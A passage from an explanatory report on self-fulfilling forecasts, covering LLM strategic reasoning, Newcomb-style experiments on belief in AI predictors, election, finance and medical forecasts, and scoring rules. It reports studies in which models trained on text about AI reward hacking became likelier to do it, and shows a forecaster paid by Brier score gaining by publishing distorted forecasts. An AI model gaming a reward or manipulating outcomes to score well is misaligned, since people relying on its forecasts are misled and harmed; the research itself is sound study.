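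The researchers either told the model how deeply the opponent reasoned or gave it 30 of the opponent's past moves and left it to work that out. The table gives the range across the four models, using the least noisy records of past moves.

| Game | Correct when told the level | Within one level when told | Correct from past moves | Within one level from past moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requesting units | 49–91% | 96–100% | 81–91% | 81–91% |
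| Auction where losers also pay | 54–93% | 96–100% | 10–18% | 78–90% |
| Dividing a sum | 49–88% | 89–94% | 1–3% | 1–6% |
| Five players in a ring | 41–87% | 81–98% | 55–66% | 56–71% |

When the models knew the opponent's level, they were rarely off by more than one step. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest exact scores because it usually stopped one step early beyond the fourth level, although it calculated the individual steps correctly. Working out the level from past moves was much harder in three of the four games, and noisier records lowered accuracy further. Forecasters of real people are seldom told those people's levels, so they also have to rely on past behaviour.

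Misjudging people's level of reasoning by one can change a forecast a lot. In the guessing game, a forecaster who mistakes level-1 players for level-2 players expects guesses of 22 instead of 33. In the traffic example, a forecaster who makes the same mistake predicts a jam where the roads will be empty. The opponents in these tests were also simpler than a real public, because they were programs with a single fixed level, while people reason to different depths and change over time.

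The models did better when they considered, in their written reasoning, what the opponent expected them to do. Sonnet 4.6 chose the correct move in 40% of the trials where it did this and in 19% of the others. But it reasoned this way in only 6% of trials, and those trials were not chosen at random, so it may have done so more often when the trial was easier.

### Why the spread of reactions matters

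Copies of one model tend to give similar answers, whereas people in a group reason in different ways. In Teo's version of the guessing game, each model's guesses clustered around one or two numbers, while human guesses were spread over several levels of reasoning. The 32-billion-parameter model answered 44.4 almost every time. Making the models' word choice more random spread most models' guesses more widely around the same number, but did not add guesses at other levels.

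The problem persists in more recent systems. *BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) compared 20 models, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro, with records of human behaviour in economic games and personality surveys. General-purpose models tended to predict the average human response more accurately than models trained specifically on behavioural data, but they underestimated how much people differ.

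This error can matter for a public forecast even if the average is exactly right. Suppose the risk of hospital overflow is 90% if nobody stays home and 30% if everyone does. Each person stays home once the published forecast reaches their own threshold, and these thresholds are spread evenly from 20% to 60%. As the forecast rises through that range, the risk falls smoothly. A forecast of 48% is correct because 70% of people then stay home, which brings the risk to 48%.

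If a model gave everyone the average threshold of 40%, its predicted risk would jump from 0.9 to 0.3 at that point, wrongly implying that no correct forecast exists. Huang and colleagues didn't measure how people respond to published forecasts, so it remains unknown how often models make this mistake.

### How people play against language models

People also change their behaviour when they believe they are facing an AI. In *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games*, Barak and Costa-Gomes (2025) had 72 students play the guessing game in groups of three for a prize of £3. Each student played once against two other students and once against ChatGPT 3.5 and Claude 2. The average guess fell from 29 against people to 23 against the models, and the share of students who picked 0 rose from 4.2% to 15.3%.

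Eleven students picked 0 against the models. Six of them said the models would be able to reason their way to 0, and four expected the models to cooperate so that everyone could share the prize. All of them were wrong about these models, which had both picked 50. The mistake didn't stop the students from winning, because any number below 50 would have won against two opponents who picked 50. People can therefore play the game and still hold a false belief about an AI afterward.

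The order of the tasks may explain part of the difference. Every student played against people first and could have understood the game better by the time they played against the models. When Barak and Costa-Gomes left out the session in which students played the three-player game before any other version, the gap in average guesses fell to about four points and was no longer statistically significant. The rise in guesses of zero was similar, from 5.6% to 16.7%, but with fewer students it fell just short of significance.

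The experiment took place in April 2024, and students who have used newer models might expect different behavior from them. It still shows why a model can't learn how people will react to it solely from records of how people react to each other. The students chose without having seen any forecast or move by the models, but their beliefs about the models were enough to change how some of them played.

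### A paid version of Newcomb's problem

*Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (Naito and Shirado, 2026) tested whether people change their behaviour merely because they think an AI has predicted it. Its four experiments, with 1,305 participants, were based on *Newcomb's problem*, a puzzle that the philosopher Robert Nozick discussed in 1969.

A participant can take two boxes, A and B, or only Box B. Box A always contains $1. An AI has already predicted the participant's choice. Box B contains $3 if the AI predicted that the participant would take only Box B, and nothing if it predicted that the participant would take both. The participant doesn't know the prediction and can't change what is in Box B.

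| | AI predicted "only Box B" | AI predicted "both boxes" |
|---|---|---|
| Participant takes only Box B | $3 | $0 |
| Participant takes both boxes | $4 | $1 |

One argument for taking both boxes is that their contents are already fixed, and taking both pays a dollar more whether Box B holds $3 or nothing. Philosophers call this causal reasoning, because it counts only what the choice can bring about. Evidential reasoning instead treats the choice as a sign of what the AI predicted. If the AI is usually right, people who take only Box B will usually find $3 in it, and people who take both will usually find it empty.

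The evidential argument works only if the AI is accurate enough. If it predicts correctly with probability *q*, taking only Box B is worth 3*q* dollars on average and taking both is worth 1 + 3(1 − *q*). These are equal when *q* = 2/3, so someone who reasons this way should take only Box B if they believe the AI is right more than two thirds of the time.

The AI in these experiments made no real prediction. In the first experiment, the researchers programmed it to "predict" that everyone would choose only Box B. They also didn't tell participants how accurate it was, so any effect came from what participants assumed about AI.

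In that experiment, 100 people read that an AI had predicted their choice, and another 100 read that a random wheel had determined the contents of Box B. In the AI group, 41% took only Box B, compared with 26% in the wheel group. The second experiment, with 601 participants, found a larger difference. Of those who read about an AI, 45% took only Box B, as did 42% of those who first exchanged eight messages with a chatbot based on GPT-4.1. In both groups with a random generator, 15.3% took only Box B.

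Across the first two experiments combined, the AI multiplied the odds of taking only Box B by 3.39 (95% confidence interval 2.45 to 4.70). People were about 1.6 times as likely to take only Box B in the first experiment and nearly three times as likely in the second. These figures are lower because odds divide the number of people who made a choice by the number who did not, rather than by the total.

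Chatting with the chatbot made no detectable difference, even though the researchers had instructed it to make people feel understood and to end by claiming to know what they would do. Mentioning AI seems to have been enough to produce the effect. People who rated their knowledge of AI more highly were more likely to take only Box B, so it is hard to attribute the effect to ignorance of the technology.

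Naito and Shirado calculate that the participants' choices reduced earnings by 10.7% to 42.9% compared with always taking both boxes. The loss is 10.7% if the AI always predicts that people will take only Box B, because those who do then get $3 instead of $4. It is 42.9% if the AI always predicts that people will take both, because those who take only Box B then get nothing instead of $1. If the AI had predicted people's choices well, those who took only Box B would have earned more on average than those who took both.

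### Whether participants conformed

Naito and Shirado conclude that believing in a predictor makes people reason evidentially and fit their choices to the prediction. After choosing in the second experiment, participants estimated how often the AI would predict their choice correctly. Their average estimate was about 62%, compared with 50% for the random generator, so they credited the AI with some ability.

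But 62% is below the two thirds that the evidential argument requires. At that accuracy, taking only Box B is worth $1.86 on average and taking both is worth $2.14. Some participants must have given estimates above two thirds, but those who took only Box B thought the AI was about as accurate as those who took both did. The researchers attribute the difference between these groups to how strongly people expect to act as they had anticipated. They didn't measure this expectation directly, but estimated it from the same choices it was supposed to explain.

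Participants explained their choices in different ways. One wrote that because the AI was accurate, the only way to get the most money was to commit to Box B. Another assumed that the AI would see them as cautious and expect them to take both boxes, so they defied the prediction and took only Box B. If that guess about the AI was right, Box B would have been empty and the participant would have received nothing.

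People who conformed and people who defied thus made the same choice, so the percentages can't distinguish them. The difference would matter if the AI announced its prediction, because only those who conformed would follow it. The experiment does show that a prediction can change behaviour even when nobody hears it. A forecaster who keeps a forecast secret may therefore still affect people who know it exists.

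A third experiment set the problem in everyday situations. Its 303 participants read three stories, about declining a job interview, turning down extra mobile data and applying for freelance work. In the interview story, a company has predicted whether a candidate will interview elsewhere and has already used that prediction to decide whether to make an offer. The candidate must now choose whether to accept another interview.

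Participants gave up the extra option in 10.6% of cases without a predictor, 26.7% with an AI predictor and 36.6% with a human expert. Human predictors therefore also produce the effect, and in these stories people gave them more weight than AI. The choices were hypothetical, though, and some participants may not have accepted that the decision was final. One explained that they didn't want to jeopardise the offer, which makes sense only if the company could still change its decision.

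### What five rounds with the same AI taught people

In the last experiment, 201 people played the box game five times and saw the AI's prediction after each round. The AI always predicted only Box B for about half of them and both boxes for the rest. Its overall accuracy rose from 50.7% in the first round to 59.2% in the last, although its predictions never changed. Naito and Shirado say this pattern is consistent with a self-fulfilling prophecy.

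Ordinary learning from payoffs can explain most of the increase. When the AI always predicted both boxes, Box B was always empty, so participants got nothing for taking only Box B and $1 for taking both. After a few rounds many people would take both, just as they would if a broken machine had left Box B empty every time. By the last round, the share of this group who took only Box B had fallen to 30.6%, so the AI was right about 69% of them. The increase came from this group, since that share stayed about the same in the other group.

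Payoffs don't explain the other group as easily. When the AI always predicted only Box B, people who took only that box got $3, but they could have had $4 by taking both boxes. Anyone who compared the amounts would have switched and made the AI less accurate. Yet about half of this group were still taking only Box B in the last round. They may have been satisfied with $3 or believed that the AI would notice if they changed, but the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

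Participants also seem to have adjusted their trust in the AI to what they saw, though slowly. The average estimate of its accuracy stayed near 58%, which Naito and Shirado report as stable, but their detailed results show that the two groups moved in opposite directions. The estimate rose by about one percentage point per round in the group where the AI always predicted both boxes, and fell by slightly more than one in the group where it always predicted only Box B.

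Naito and Shirado point out that 30.6% is still twice the 15.3% who took only Box B with a random generator in the second experiment, and they take this as a sign that the AI's influence persists after repeated failure. But this compares different experiments, and the people with the random generator had made only one choice. The share taking only Box B was also still falling, so more rounds might have closed the gap.

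A control group could have settled the question by playing for the same amounts against a wheel that landed on the same side every time. The researchers left out a random control because presenting a random generator as having a steady expectation about someone would have required deception. If people had switched to both boxes equally fast with the wheel, the empty box alone would have explained the AI's growing accuracy. If they had switched faster, belief in the AI would have been keeping some of them from switching, making its prediction of "both boxes" less accurate.

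## How much published forecasts have moved outcomes

People in a laboratory changed a choice worth a few dollars because they thought an AI had predicted it. Outside the laboratory, a forecast's effect is harder to isolate, because many other things affect an election, a share price or a patient's health, and researchers can't observe what would have happened if no one had published the forecast. Some researchers have found ways around this problem, mostly in elections and finance. In medicine the clearest work is mathematical, and claims about forecasts of AI progress rest largely on argument.

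### Win probabilities and voter turnout

American news outlets used to report election polls mainly as vote shares. Many now also publish each candidate's chance of winning, and the two numbers can look very different for the same race. The statistician Andrew Gelman (2020), in *So what about that claim that probabilistic election forecasts depress voter turnout*, takes a candidate who polls at 52% with a standard error of two points. The candidate is one standard error ahead of a tie, so the chance of winning the popular vote is

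Φ((52 − 50) / 2) = Φ(1) ≈ 84%,

where Φ gives the share of a bell curve that lies below a given point. Reporters would once have called this race a statistical tie.

A voter who sees 84% may decide that the race is over. In the usual model of turnout, someone votes if

P × B + D > C,

where *P* is the perceived chance of casting the deciding vote, *B* is the benefit if the preferred candidate wins, *D* is the sense of duty and *C* is the cost of voting. A confident forecast lowers *P*. In a national election *P* is tiny anyway, so it might seem too small to matter. Gelman disagrees, because a voter who cares about the whole country counts a benefit that grows with the population. *P* shrinks at about the same rate as *B* grows, so the closeness of the race still affects the decision.

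In the first of two experiments in *Projecting Confidence* (Westwood, Messing and Lelkes, 2020), 4,151 members of a survey panel saw a forecast for a hypothetical race, either as a chance of winning or as the equivalent vote share with a margin of error. Those who saw the chance of winning were much more certain that the leading candidate would win. The researchers report p-values below 10⁻¹¹ on the paper's project page, so the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. About one person in ten confused the two formats, for example by reading an 85% chance of winning as 85% of the votes.

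The second experiment measured behaviour through an economic game that copied a voter's incentives, including a cost for voting. According to the Pew Research Center, 1,171 people recruited online played several rounds. They voted less often as the forecast odds moved away from even, while forecasts of vote share made no detectable difference. Because the researchers controlled which forecasts people saw, little else could explain the result. But a game can't reproduce the sense of duty, campaigning and social pressure that lead people to vote in real elections.

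Evidence from real elections is mixed. In surveys from 1952 to 2016, people who expected one candidate to win "by quite a bit" were about 2.5% less likely to vote than people who expected a close race. The link remained after Westwood and colleagues controlled for past voting, party and the actual margin. But people who expect an easy win may differ in other ways, and their expectation may not have come from a forecast.

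The largest cited effect comes from French overseas territories, where turnout was 12 percentage points lower when people voted after the release of exit polls. Researchers could make this comparison because the voting rules changed, so it rules out other causes better than a survey does. However, an exit poll is close to an announcement of the result. Studies of American elections that television networks called before polls had closed in the West generally found only small drops in turnout there.

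Gerber, Hoffman and colleagues (2017), in *One in a Million*, tested more directly whether beliefs about how close a race is affect turnout. During the 2010 elections for state governor, they asked voters how close they thought the race was, then showed them polls that suggested either a close race or a comfortable lead. The polls changed people's beliefs but had no detectable effect on whether they voted. A larger experiment in 2014 also found little effect. Westwood and colleagues object that researchers who send such messages by postcard can't check whether voters read them. That doesn't explain the 2010 result, because those voters changed their beliefs after seeing the polls. In a separate experiment, telephone calls about polls showing a closer race raised turnout among people who answered.

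*Projecting Confidence* also drew quick criticism. Nate Silver, the founder of FiveThirtyEight, said its experiment contradicted its claim because people were underconfident after seeing probabilities. Gelman looked for this result in the paper and couldn't find it. Oleg Urminsky and Lucy Shen, who had run similar experiments, agreed that the format of a forecast changes beliefs. In one of their studies, people who saw Hillary Clinton's chance of winning in 2016 guessed she would get 60.5% of the vote, when the forecast was 52.6%. People who saw only the forecast vote share underestimated her chance of winning.

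Urminsky and Shen doubted that these errors change turnout. Across four of their studies with 854 people, the format had no significant effect on whether people said they would vote (p = 0.13). *Projecting Confidence* replied that saying one will vote takes no effort. In that paper's first experiment, 93% of people said they would vote, which left little room for a forecast to make a difference. Urminsky also pointed out that people misread forecasts least in close races, where a few missing votes matter most. They misread them more in lopsided races, but many more people would have to stay home to change the winner.

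Gelman remained undecided. He distrusts claims that small interventions have big effects on behaviour, but a small effect can matter in a close election. Suppose that one voter in five follows forecasts, that a confident forecast makes them 5% less likely to vote, and that two thirds of them support the favourite. About 1% of all votes are lost, two thirds of them from the favourite, so the favourite's lead shrinks by about a third of a percentage point. The forecast would then be slightly self-defeating. A shift of that size could decide an extremely close election, but it would be almost impossible to detect in the result.

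### Prices that donors and journalists watch

A forecast could also affect an election by influencing the smaller group of people who fund and report on campaigns. Nechepurenko (2026) argues in *Price as Focal Point* that prediction markets have this effect. A *focal point* is something people coordinate around because each expects the others to notice it. Many donors may privately doubt a candidate but keep giving because they don't know how many others share the doubt. When the candidate's market price falls, they all learn at once that others share it, and each knows that the others have seen the price fall too.

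Not every price change should have this effect, so Nechepurenko proposes a credibility score:

credibility = persistence × (1 − two-sidedness) × (1 − concentration).

Persistence is above 1 when small price moves build on each other and below 1 when they reverse. Two-sidedness is close to 1 when buying and selling are balanced, which suggests that traders disagree. Concentration is close to 1 when a few traders dominate. The table applies the score to the price of a Trump victory on Polymarket in 2024.

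| Event | Immediate change in price | Change after four hours | Estimated credibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate between Biden and Trump | +11.1 points | +2.0 points | 0.15 |
| Assassination attempt on Trump | +10.9 points | +10.9 points | 0.68 |
| Biden's withdrawal | −3.9 points | −2.0 points | 0.22 |

The debate and the assassination attempt initially moved the price by almost the same amount, but only the change after the assassination attempt lasted. Nechepurenko predicts that this lasting change influenced donors and journalists much more. The scores are rough because Nechepurenko had no data on concentration, assumed it was moderate, and judged two-sidedness only qualitatively. More importantly, the paper doesn't measure what donors or journalists did, so the scores only rank how influential prices should have been.

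Biden's withdrawal from the 2024 presidential race shows why it is difficult to test whether a forecast changed an outcome. On Polymarket, the probability that he would withdraw rose from about 19% before the debate to about 50% by the next day, and he withdrew within a month. The market price may have encouraged donors to stop giving, but they had also seen the debate, polls and news coverage, and might have stopped anyway. Nechepurenko acknowledges that separating these causes would require a price change unrelated to the candidate's real prospects, and leaves the size of the effect open.

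Two famous misses are even weaker evidence that forecasts change outcomes. Betting markets gave Remain about a 75% chance on the day of the Brexit referendum, and major forecasts gave Clinton 84–90% in October 2016. Both lost, possibly because supporters who were confident of winning stayed home. But events with a 25% chance happen one time in four even when the forecast has no effect on them.

An error by FiveThirtyEight came closer to what Nechepurenko asks for. On election night in 2018, its live forecast misread partial vote counts and gave Republicans a 60% chance of keeping the House of Representatives. According to Westwood and colleagues, the price of a Republican victory on the betting site PredictIt then rose above 50%, and yields on American government bonds briefly rose by 0.02 to 0.04 percentage points. Financial experts thought bond traders had begun to expect the higher inflation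 that might follow a Republican win. Little else was happening at the time, so the forecast is a plausible cause. But bettors could see the same partial counts and may have misread them on their own. The error also came too late to affect many votes, so it is much weaker evidence that a forecast can move an election than that it can move prices.

### Trading signals that fade

In financial markets, a forecast can remove the profit it predicts. If traders learn that a certain kind of share is likely to rise next month, they buy it now. Their purchases raise today's price, which leaves less of a rise for next month.

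In *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?* (2016), McLean and Pontiff rebuilt trading strategies based on 97 characteristics that academic papers had claimed could predict share returns. They compared returns in three periods: the years covered by the original data, the years between the end of that data and publication, and the years after publication. Compared with the first period, average returns were 26% lower in the second and 58% lower in the third.

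The middle period matters because some predictors only looked good by luck. Researchers test many characteristics and publish those that worked, and the lucky ones stop working on new data even if nobody has read about them. McLean and Pontiff treat the 26% fall as the most that such luck could explain. They attribute the remaining 32 percentage points to investors who learned of the predictor from the paper and traded on it.

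Other changes over these decades, such as cheaper trading, could also have weakened the strategies. But the papers came out in different years, so a market-wide change would not line up with all of their publication dates. Returns also held up better when a strategy relied on shares that are risky or expensive to trade, as one would expect if traders were competing the profits away. These findings are among the strongest evidence that publishing forecasts changes the outcomes they describe. However, the measured effect is an average over many predictors, and a good part of the predictability survived.

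Signals from language models may fade in a similar way. In *Can ChatGPT Forecast Stock Price Movements?*, Lopez-Lira and Tang had ChatGPT judge whether news headlines were good or bad for a company and tested a strategy that traded on the answers. They report that its returns fell as the use of language models spread, which fits the idea that more traders were acting on the same reading of the news. However, the fall is a single trend over a few years, without the spread of publication dates that helped McLean and Pontiff, so changes in the market could also explain some of it.

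Prediction markets are smaller, so one successful forecaster can use up much of the available profit. Scott Alexander writes in Astral Codex Ten that the founder of the forecasting company Preseen told him its AI had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. The founder said it could not do the same again, because the AI had already taken most of the easy money and people with similar systems were starting to compete for the rest. This is one founder's account, and luck may have contributed to the results. But a backtest on those seven months would not reveal the problem he describes, because it would be run as if the same bets were still available at the same prices.

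### A model that improves as patients get worse

When a treatment is scarce or has serious side effects, doctors may reserve it for patients who are predicted to do well. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) proves that using a prediction model this way can harm patients while the model's measured performance stays the same or improves.

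In their example, a hospital gives radiotherapy to everyone with a certain end-stage cancer and wants to spare some of them the side effects. It uses its records to build a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast a tumour grows. Of 200 patients, half have slow-growing tumours and half have fast-growing ones. With treatment, 70 of the first group and 50 of the second survive for six months. The model correctly predicts survival rates of 70% and 50%, and the hospital decides to treat only patients whose predicted survival is above 60%.

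Fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital is now withholding treatment from the patients who need it. Suppose only 30 of them survive without it. The patients with slow-growing tumours still receive the treatment, although they gain nothing from it in this example, and 70 of them survive as before, so the new policy causes 20 more deaths overall.

Hospitals often judge a model by its *AUC*, which measures how well it ranks patients. Take one patient who survived and one who died, both at random. The AUC is the probability that the model had given the survivor the better prediction, with ties counted as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Before the change, there were 120 survivors and 80 deaths, which makes 9,600 pairs. The model ranked 3,500 of these correctly and gave equal predictions in 4,600, so

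AUC before = (3,500 + 4,600/2) / 9,600 ≈ 0.60.

Afterwards there are 100 survivors and 100 deaths. The model ranks 4,900 of the 10,000 pairs correctly and ties on 4,200, so

AUC after = (4,900 + 4,200/2) / 10,000 = 0.70.

The score has improved because the patients the model expected to do badly now do even worse. The score can worsen when doctors treat high-risk patients. Suppose a model identifies 100 people with a 30% risk of a heart attack and 100 with a 10% risk, and a drug halves the risk in the first group.

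| | Radiotherapy withheld from patients with poor predicted survival | Drug given to people with high predicted risk |
|---|---|---|
| Group with the worse prediction, before | 50 of 100 survive | 30 of 100 have a heart attack |
| Group with the worse prediction, after | 30 of 100 survive | 15 of 100 have a heart attack |
| Other group, before and after | 70 of 100 survive | 10 of 100 have a heart attack |
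| AUC before | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| AUC after | 0.70 | 0.56 |
| Effect on patients | 20 more deaths | 15 fewer heart attacks |

A hospital that watched only the AUC would keep the harmful model and might withdraw the useful one.

A calibration check would reveal a change, since the model predicted 50% survival for a group in which only 30% now survive. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model calibrated before use stays calibrated afterwards only if it changed nobody's treatment, or changed it only where treatment has no effect. They conclude that a model calibrated both before and after use is useless for deciding on treatment. But refitting the model would hide the problem again. The new model would correctly predict 30% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, and the hospital would continue to withhold treatment from them. Its records would no longer include any treated patients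 with such tumours, so it could not use them to measure the policy's harm.

These results assume that doctors previously treated everyone or no one, that the model distinguishes only two groups, and that the mix of patients stays the same. If so, a hospital can sometimes tell harm from benefit using the change in AUC and its earlier treatment policy. In the radiotherapy case, patients with good predictions are treated as before, so the AUC can rise only if the other patients' outcomes have worsened. If the hospital had previously treated no one and used the model to start treating patients with good predictions, the same rise would mean that those patients had benefited.

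The paper uses simulations instead of patient records, so it doesn't estimate how many people such models have harmed. In an earlier version (2023), some harmful policies raised the AUC by more than 0.1, even when the simulations included only treatments that help on average. Doctors do withhold care on the basis of predictions. In small-cell lung cancer, for instance, they use the Manchester score partly to spare patients with a poor predicted outcome from treatment that is unlikely to help.

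*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes how such a rule could also hide medical progress. Suppose an intensive care unit doesn't offer ECMO, in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, to patients whose predicted chance of survival is below 10%. The model puts people with severe lung failure who have had a stem-cell transplant in this group. If ECMO later improves enough to save many of them, the unit won't find out, because it no longer offers them the treatment. This example is hypothetical too. To measure the harm in a real hospital, researchers would have to know how the same patients would have done under the old policy. A simple comparison of survival before and after the policy changed could also reflect other changes in care.

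### Moore's law and forecasts of AI

In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, observed that the number of components on a chip was doubling at a regular rate. Chip makers came to use his observation as a schedule. Moore later said it had become "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because every company knew it would fall behind if it didn't keep up (quoted in Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for RAND). The American semiconductor industry's 1994 roadmap used the trend as its baseline, so suppliers and manufacturers could plan for the same generation of chips at the same time.

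The mechanism is plausible, and Moore knew the industry well, but the size of the effect is hard to estimate because nobody can observe how much slower progress would have been without Moore's law. Moore made his observation almost thirty years before that roadmap, and companies had a strong commercial reason to make better chips even without a shared schedule.

Sarma and colleagues argue that similar effects follow from forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. Forecasts that AGI is near can attract money and researchers, which would bring it nearer. They can also alarm governments into regulating, which might delay it. Forecasts that it is far away may reduce investment or make people complacent. The direction of the net effect is therefore unclear, and the review doesn't estimate its size.

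Expected dates for AGI have moved much closer in recent years while investment has grown. This would happen if forecasts were attracting money, but also if better AI systems were impressing both forecasters and investors. Investment also influences forecasts, since some extrapolate from spending on computing power. Sarma and colleagues note that forecasters and the people building AI often know each other, so agreement between them may partly reflect shared opinions.

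Some people claim that particular essays have changed AI policy or investment. *AI 2027*, published in April 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo and co-authors, is a detailed scenario in which AI systems take over AI research within a few years. Vice President JD Vance said in an interview the following month that he had read it. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* argued that AGI by 2027 was plausible, later started an investment fund with the same name. These facts show that the essays found an audience and that at least one author attracted money. To show that an essay changed policy or overall investment, someone would have to identify a decision that would have been different without it.

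The date AGI eventually arrives won't settle the question either. Kokotajlo has since moved his own estimate from about 2027 to about 2030. If AGI arrives later than in the scenario, the essay might have frightened people into slowing down, or its authors might have overestimated the pace of progress.

Alexander got forecasts of 1% from FutureSearch's system and 2.2% from Preseen's for a treaty between the United States and China to slow down AI. These forecasts could affect their own outcome more directly, because his movement is campaigning for such a treaty. Suppose the campaign raises the chance of a treaty from 1% to 3%. A published forecast of 1% is correct if the movement believes it and gives up, and a published forecast of 3% is correct if the campaign continues. Both are fixed points, but the treaty is three times as likely if the forecaster publishes 3%.

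There will probably be no treaty in either case, so the outcome would be almost no evidence of which forecast was better or whether a forecast had discouraged anyone. Alexander didn't trust the forecasts enough to give up, but such doubt will be harder to maintain as these systems' record on ordinary questions improves.

### Forecasts that become training data

Forecasts about AI can also affect AI systems without persuading any person. Language models' training text includes predictions about how future AI will behave. A model trained on many descriptions of AI deceiving its users might become more likely to deceive its own, which would make the predictions self-fulfilling.

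For *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, varying how much of the text discussed AI that behaves badly or well. Models trained on more text about misbehaving AI made more harmful choices in tests. Extra documents about well-behaved AI reduced the rate of such choices from 45% to 9%. The later training developers use to turn a model into an assistant weakened these differences but didn't remove them.

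An experiment that Anthropic published in 2025 found a similar effect on a narrower behaviour. The researchers trained models on documents that discussed reward hacking, which means getting a high score by cheating on a task, but did not demonstrate it. Models trained on documents saying that AI systems do this became more likely to do it, although further training removed the most serious behaviour. Because the researchers chose the text, the experiment rules out other causes much better than any study of *AI 2027* could.

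Neither experiment measured the effect of forecasts as people normally publish them. The researchers wrote large numbers of documents for the experiments, while a single essay is a tiny part of a commercial model's training text. The documents also described how AI behaves, which a model can imitate, whereas a prediction that AGI will arrive in 2027 contains no comparable behaviour to copy. The experiments therefore support the worry that repeated predictions of bad behaviour could encourage it, but not the idea that predicting an early date makes AI advance faster.

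### When the effect is large

The size of the effect depends roughly on three things multiplied together:

shift in outcome ≈ share of decision-makers who use the forecast × change in what they do × effect of that change.

In the radiotherapy example, the hospital uses the forecast for every patient and stops all treatment in one group, which lowers that group's survival by 1 × 1 × 20 = 20 percentage points. In the election example, a fifth of voters follow forecasts, their turnout falls by 5%, and the favourite leads among them by about 33 points, so the shift is 0.2 × 0.05 × 33, or about 0.3 points. Both examples use invented inputs, but they show why a forecast that only a few doctors see can change outcomes far more than one that millions of voters see.

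People's reasons for acting matter as much as the size of the audience. A trader who learns of a published signal can earn money by using it, and the trade moves the price. A voter who learns that the race looks decided saves an hour at most by staying home, and may still vote out of habit or duty. Credibility matters too, which may be why the French exit polls had a much larger effect than ordinary polls did in the governors' races.

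Published forecasts do not necessarily have the largest effects in the fields where those effects are best measured. Finance has decades of prices and dozens of publication dates to study, whereas a hospital that applies the same rule to every patient has no comparison group. The effects of AI progress forecasts are even harder to study. A few companies and governments make many of the decisions that determine how fast AI advances, so a forecast that convinced them could have a very large effect, but researchers would have only one history in which to look for it.

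## What a forecaster rewarded for accuracy does with its influence

A health office that knows how people react can publish 56.25% and be right, but whether it does depends on what it gains by being right. Suppose the office knows the whole response curve and the government pays it more for more accurate forecasts. It can then earn more either by describing the risk better or by publishing a number that makes the outcome easier to predict.

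### Why the Brier score normally rewards honesty

Forecasters often measure accuracy with the *Brier score*, which for a single event is the squared error

(p − y)²,

where *p* is the forecast and *y* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't.

Suppose a forecaster believes that the event has probability *q*, and nothing the forecaster publishes can change that. The expected score is

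q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The last term measures how uncertain the event is, and the forecaster can't affect it. The only way to lower the total is to bring *p* closer to *q*, so the forecaster does best by honestly reporting *q*. If *q* is 70%, publishing 70% gives an expected score of 0.21 and publishing 90% gives 0.25. A scoring rule is called *proper* if reporting your true probability gives the best expected score. The logarithmic score used in next-token training is also proper.

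If the forecast affects the event, *q* becomes r(p), and the expected score is the performative risk described earlier. The forecaster can then change the uncertainty term too.

### Two examples

For the hospitals, r(p) = 0.9 − 0.6p, and the expected Brier score works out as

0.9 − 2.4p + 2.2p².

The expected score is lowest at p = 2.4/4.4, or about 0.545, although the only correct forecast is 0.5625. If the office publishes one percentage point less than the correct forecast, the true probability rises to 56.85%, so the forecast is wrong by 1.6 points. The squared error adds less than 0.0003 to the score, but the event's probability is now further from 50%, which lowers the uncertainty term by almost 0.0008.

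The same thing happens with nearly any curve. The penalty for a small error is the error squared, while the gain from making the event more predictable is roughly proportional to the error. The forecaster therefore scores better by lying slightly, unless the curve is flat at the correct forecast or that forecast is exactly 50%.

The office gains less than 0.001 by publishing 54.5%, but a self-fulfilling forecast can give a much stronger incentive. Suppose a bank's probability of failure is

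r(p) = 0.2 + 0.6p

once someone has published *p*. The expected score is then 0.2 + 0.2p − 0.2p².

| Published forecast | True probability of failure | Squared gap between them | Uncertainty of the event | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 0.040 | 0.160 | 0.200 |
| 25% | 35% | 0.010 | 0.228 | 0.238 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| 75% | 65% | 0.010 | 0.228 | 0.238 |
| 100% | 80% | 0.040 | 0.160 | 0.200 |

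The only correct forecast, 50%, has the worst score. Forecasts of 0% and 100% tie for the best, though each is wrong by 20 points. But over a hundred such banks, forecasting 100% leads to 60 more failures than forecasting 0%.

For a slightly weaker bank, with the curve 0.22 + 0.6p, the two forecasts no longer tie. Publishing 100% has a better expected score (0.18) than publishing 0% (0.22). A forecaster who cares only about the score will therefore announce that the bank is certain to fail, and 82% of such banks will then fail. When the curve is a straight line, the coefficient of p² in the expected score is one minus twice the slope. If the slope is greater than one half, this coefficient is negative, and the best-scoring forecast is always 0% or 100%.

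### How far the best score can be from the truth

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) prove in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* that every strictly proper scoring rule, meaning one under which only the honest report is best, has the weakness seen in these examples. For any such rule and any forecast between 0 and 1, there is a response curve for which that forecast is the only correct one, yet a wrong forecast scores better. They also show that for a smooth curve picked at random from a broad family, a best-scoring forecast between 0 and 1 is almost never correct.

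They then bound the size of the error. If *L* is the steepest slope of the response curve and *p* is the forecast with the best expected Brier score, then for a yes-or-no event

|r(p) − p| ≤ L × |p − 0.5|.

In the hospital example, the right-hand side is 0.6 × 0.045, or 2.7 percentage points, which equals the gap between the published 54.5% and the true 57.3%, apart from rounding. For the bank, the limit is 30 points and the actual gap is 20. Since *p* is never more than 0.5 away from 0.5, the gap can't exceed half the slope. If the audience moves the outcome by one point for every ten points published, the best-scoring forecast is at most five points off.

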